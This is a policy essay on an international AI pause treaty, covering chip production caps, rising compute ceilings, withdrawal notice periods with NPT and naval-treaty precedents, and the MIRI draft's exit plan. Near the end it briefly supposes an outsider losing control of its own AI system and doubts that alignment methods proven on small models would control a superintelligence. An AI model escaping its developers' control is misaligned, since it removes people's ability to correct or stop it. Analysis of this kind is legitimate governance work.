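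Even a serious build-up of computing hardware would not prove that racing ahead was safer. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that building smarter models as soon as possible does not solve alignment. It adds that Sam Altman cited the risk of such a build-up in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build much more computing hardware.

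The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The cap would have to limit computing power as well as the number of chips, because new chips may be faster than the ones they replace. Chipmakers would lose a lot of business.

AI Impacts prefers safety audits of training runs, or a ceiling that rises gradually, to a limit that ends all at once. If the parties doubled a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP every six months, it would reach 10²⁶ in 3.3 years, and they could stop raising it at any point if a model looked dangerous. But a gradual release only works while the parties obey the agreement. If the agreement collapses, a past limit on chip production still helps, because fewer chips exist for training models.

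### Leaving early

Most arms-control treaties let a member withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The NPT requires three months' notice, and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required six. The Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year, and members could not give notice during its first three years. The United States has left it twice, so other countries in an AI pause with the United States would have to allow for the possibility that a new president would withdraw.

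North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT shows how little a notice period can achieve. It announced the withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many NPT members have never accepted that North Korea left legally, but it kept its reactor and its plutonium. It tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions did not make it give up its weapons.

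The MIRI draft is meant to prevent a similar exit. A member that leaves must give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the others may still use force against it. A small state might comply, but a great power that had decided to race would probably keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but the two countries would have to install them while they still trusted each other enough to do so.

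Finke's four months comes from a different concern, that members should be free to respond before a non-participating state with enough chips to reach the limit catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If training took another month, the outsider would have its model after five. A member that noticed the construction at once would be free after four months under Finke's rule, a month before the model was ready, but after twelve under MIRI's, seven months too late. If the member took three months to notice, it would be free two months too late even under Finke's rule.

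A short notice period also helps a member that simply wants to race, because the others have less time to persuade it to stay. Finke would therefore leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically reach the frontier. International law lets a state leave some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Since negotiators foresee an outsider catching up, they should write their response into the agreement.

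### Releasing everyone or matching the outsider

The agreement could release all members at once, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for all five powers at the end of 1936. The agreement could instead allow a limited response, as the London Naval Treaty of 1930 did. That treaty let a member build more warships if an outsider's construction threatened its security, and the other members could then make proportionate increases.

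Suppose an outsider has 10,000 chips and can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, ten times the members' ceiling. If the treaty released two members with a million chips each, each could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time, and they would soon be racing each other at a hundred times the outsider's scale. Under a matching clause, the members could instead raise their ceiling to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and keep their inspections. They would need a larger margin if the outsider had better algorithms, which is likely if the members had banned algorithmic research.

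A clause that releases everyone is simple, and it gives an outsider that fears a race with the great powers a reason to hold back. But it lets a single small state end the pause for everyone, and a member that wanted to restart could secretly help that state. Matching is safer against a small outsider, provided the ceiling comes down again when the outsider stops.

Members would struggle to match an outsider they can't measure. In 1938, the United States, Britain and France raised their battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons after Japan refused to disclose its plans. Japan was building ships of more than 60,000 tons. A member that wants to race can also exaggerate the outsider's progress. Three tenfold increases would raise a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷. If the outsider is China, matching would soon amount to a race. Matching also wouldn't protect anyone if the outsider lost control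 of its own system.

### Whether the MIRI draft has an exit plan

Some supporters of Plan A, which would let companies keep developing AI slowly, say the MIRI draft has no good exit plan. They think researchers could make much faster progress on alignment with more capable models that they can still control. The draft would ban AI research and stop larger training runs, which could slow the work that would make it safe to resume development.

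Defenders reply that the Executive Council can relax the rules once developers produce credible evidence of safety, and that people will know more by then and should decide what counts as credible. Scher and colleagues also describe two later stages. The world first works on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power, and then builds superintelligence safely. Their possible conditions for lifting the limits include years of successful alignment research, an established consensus that the methods work, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring.

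The critics answer that once the council starts approving development on such evidence, it will in effect be running Plan A. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how capable the models should be while researchers work on alignment. The draft has a procedure for ending the halt but does not specify how much evidence would be enough. Successful research on small models might not convince the council that the same methods would control a superintelligence. The council could allow safety researchers to train a few stronger models in a guarded data centre, but only after judging that those models were safe to build.
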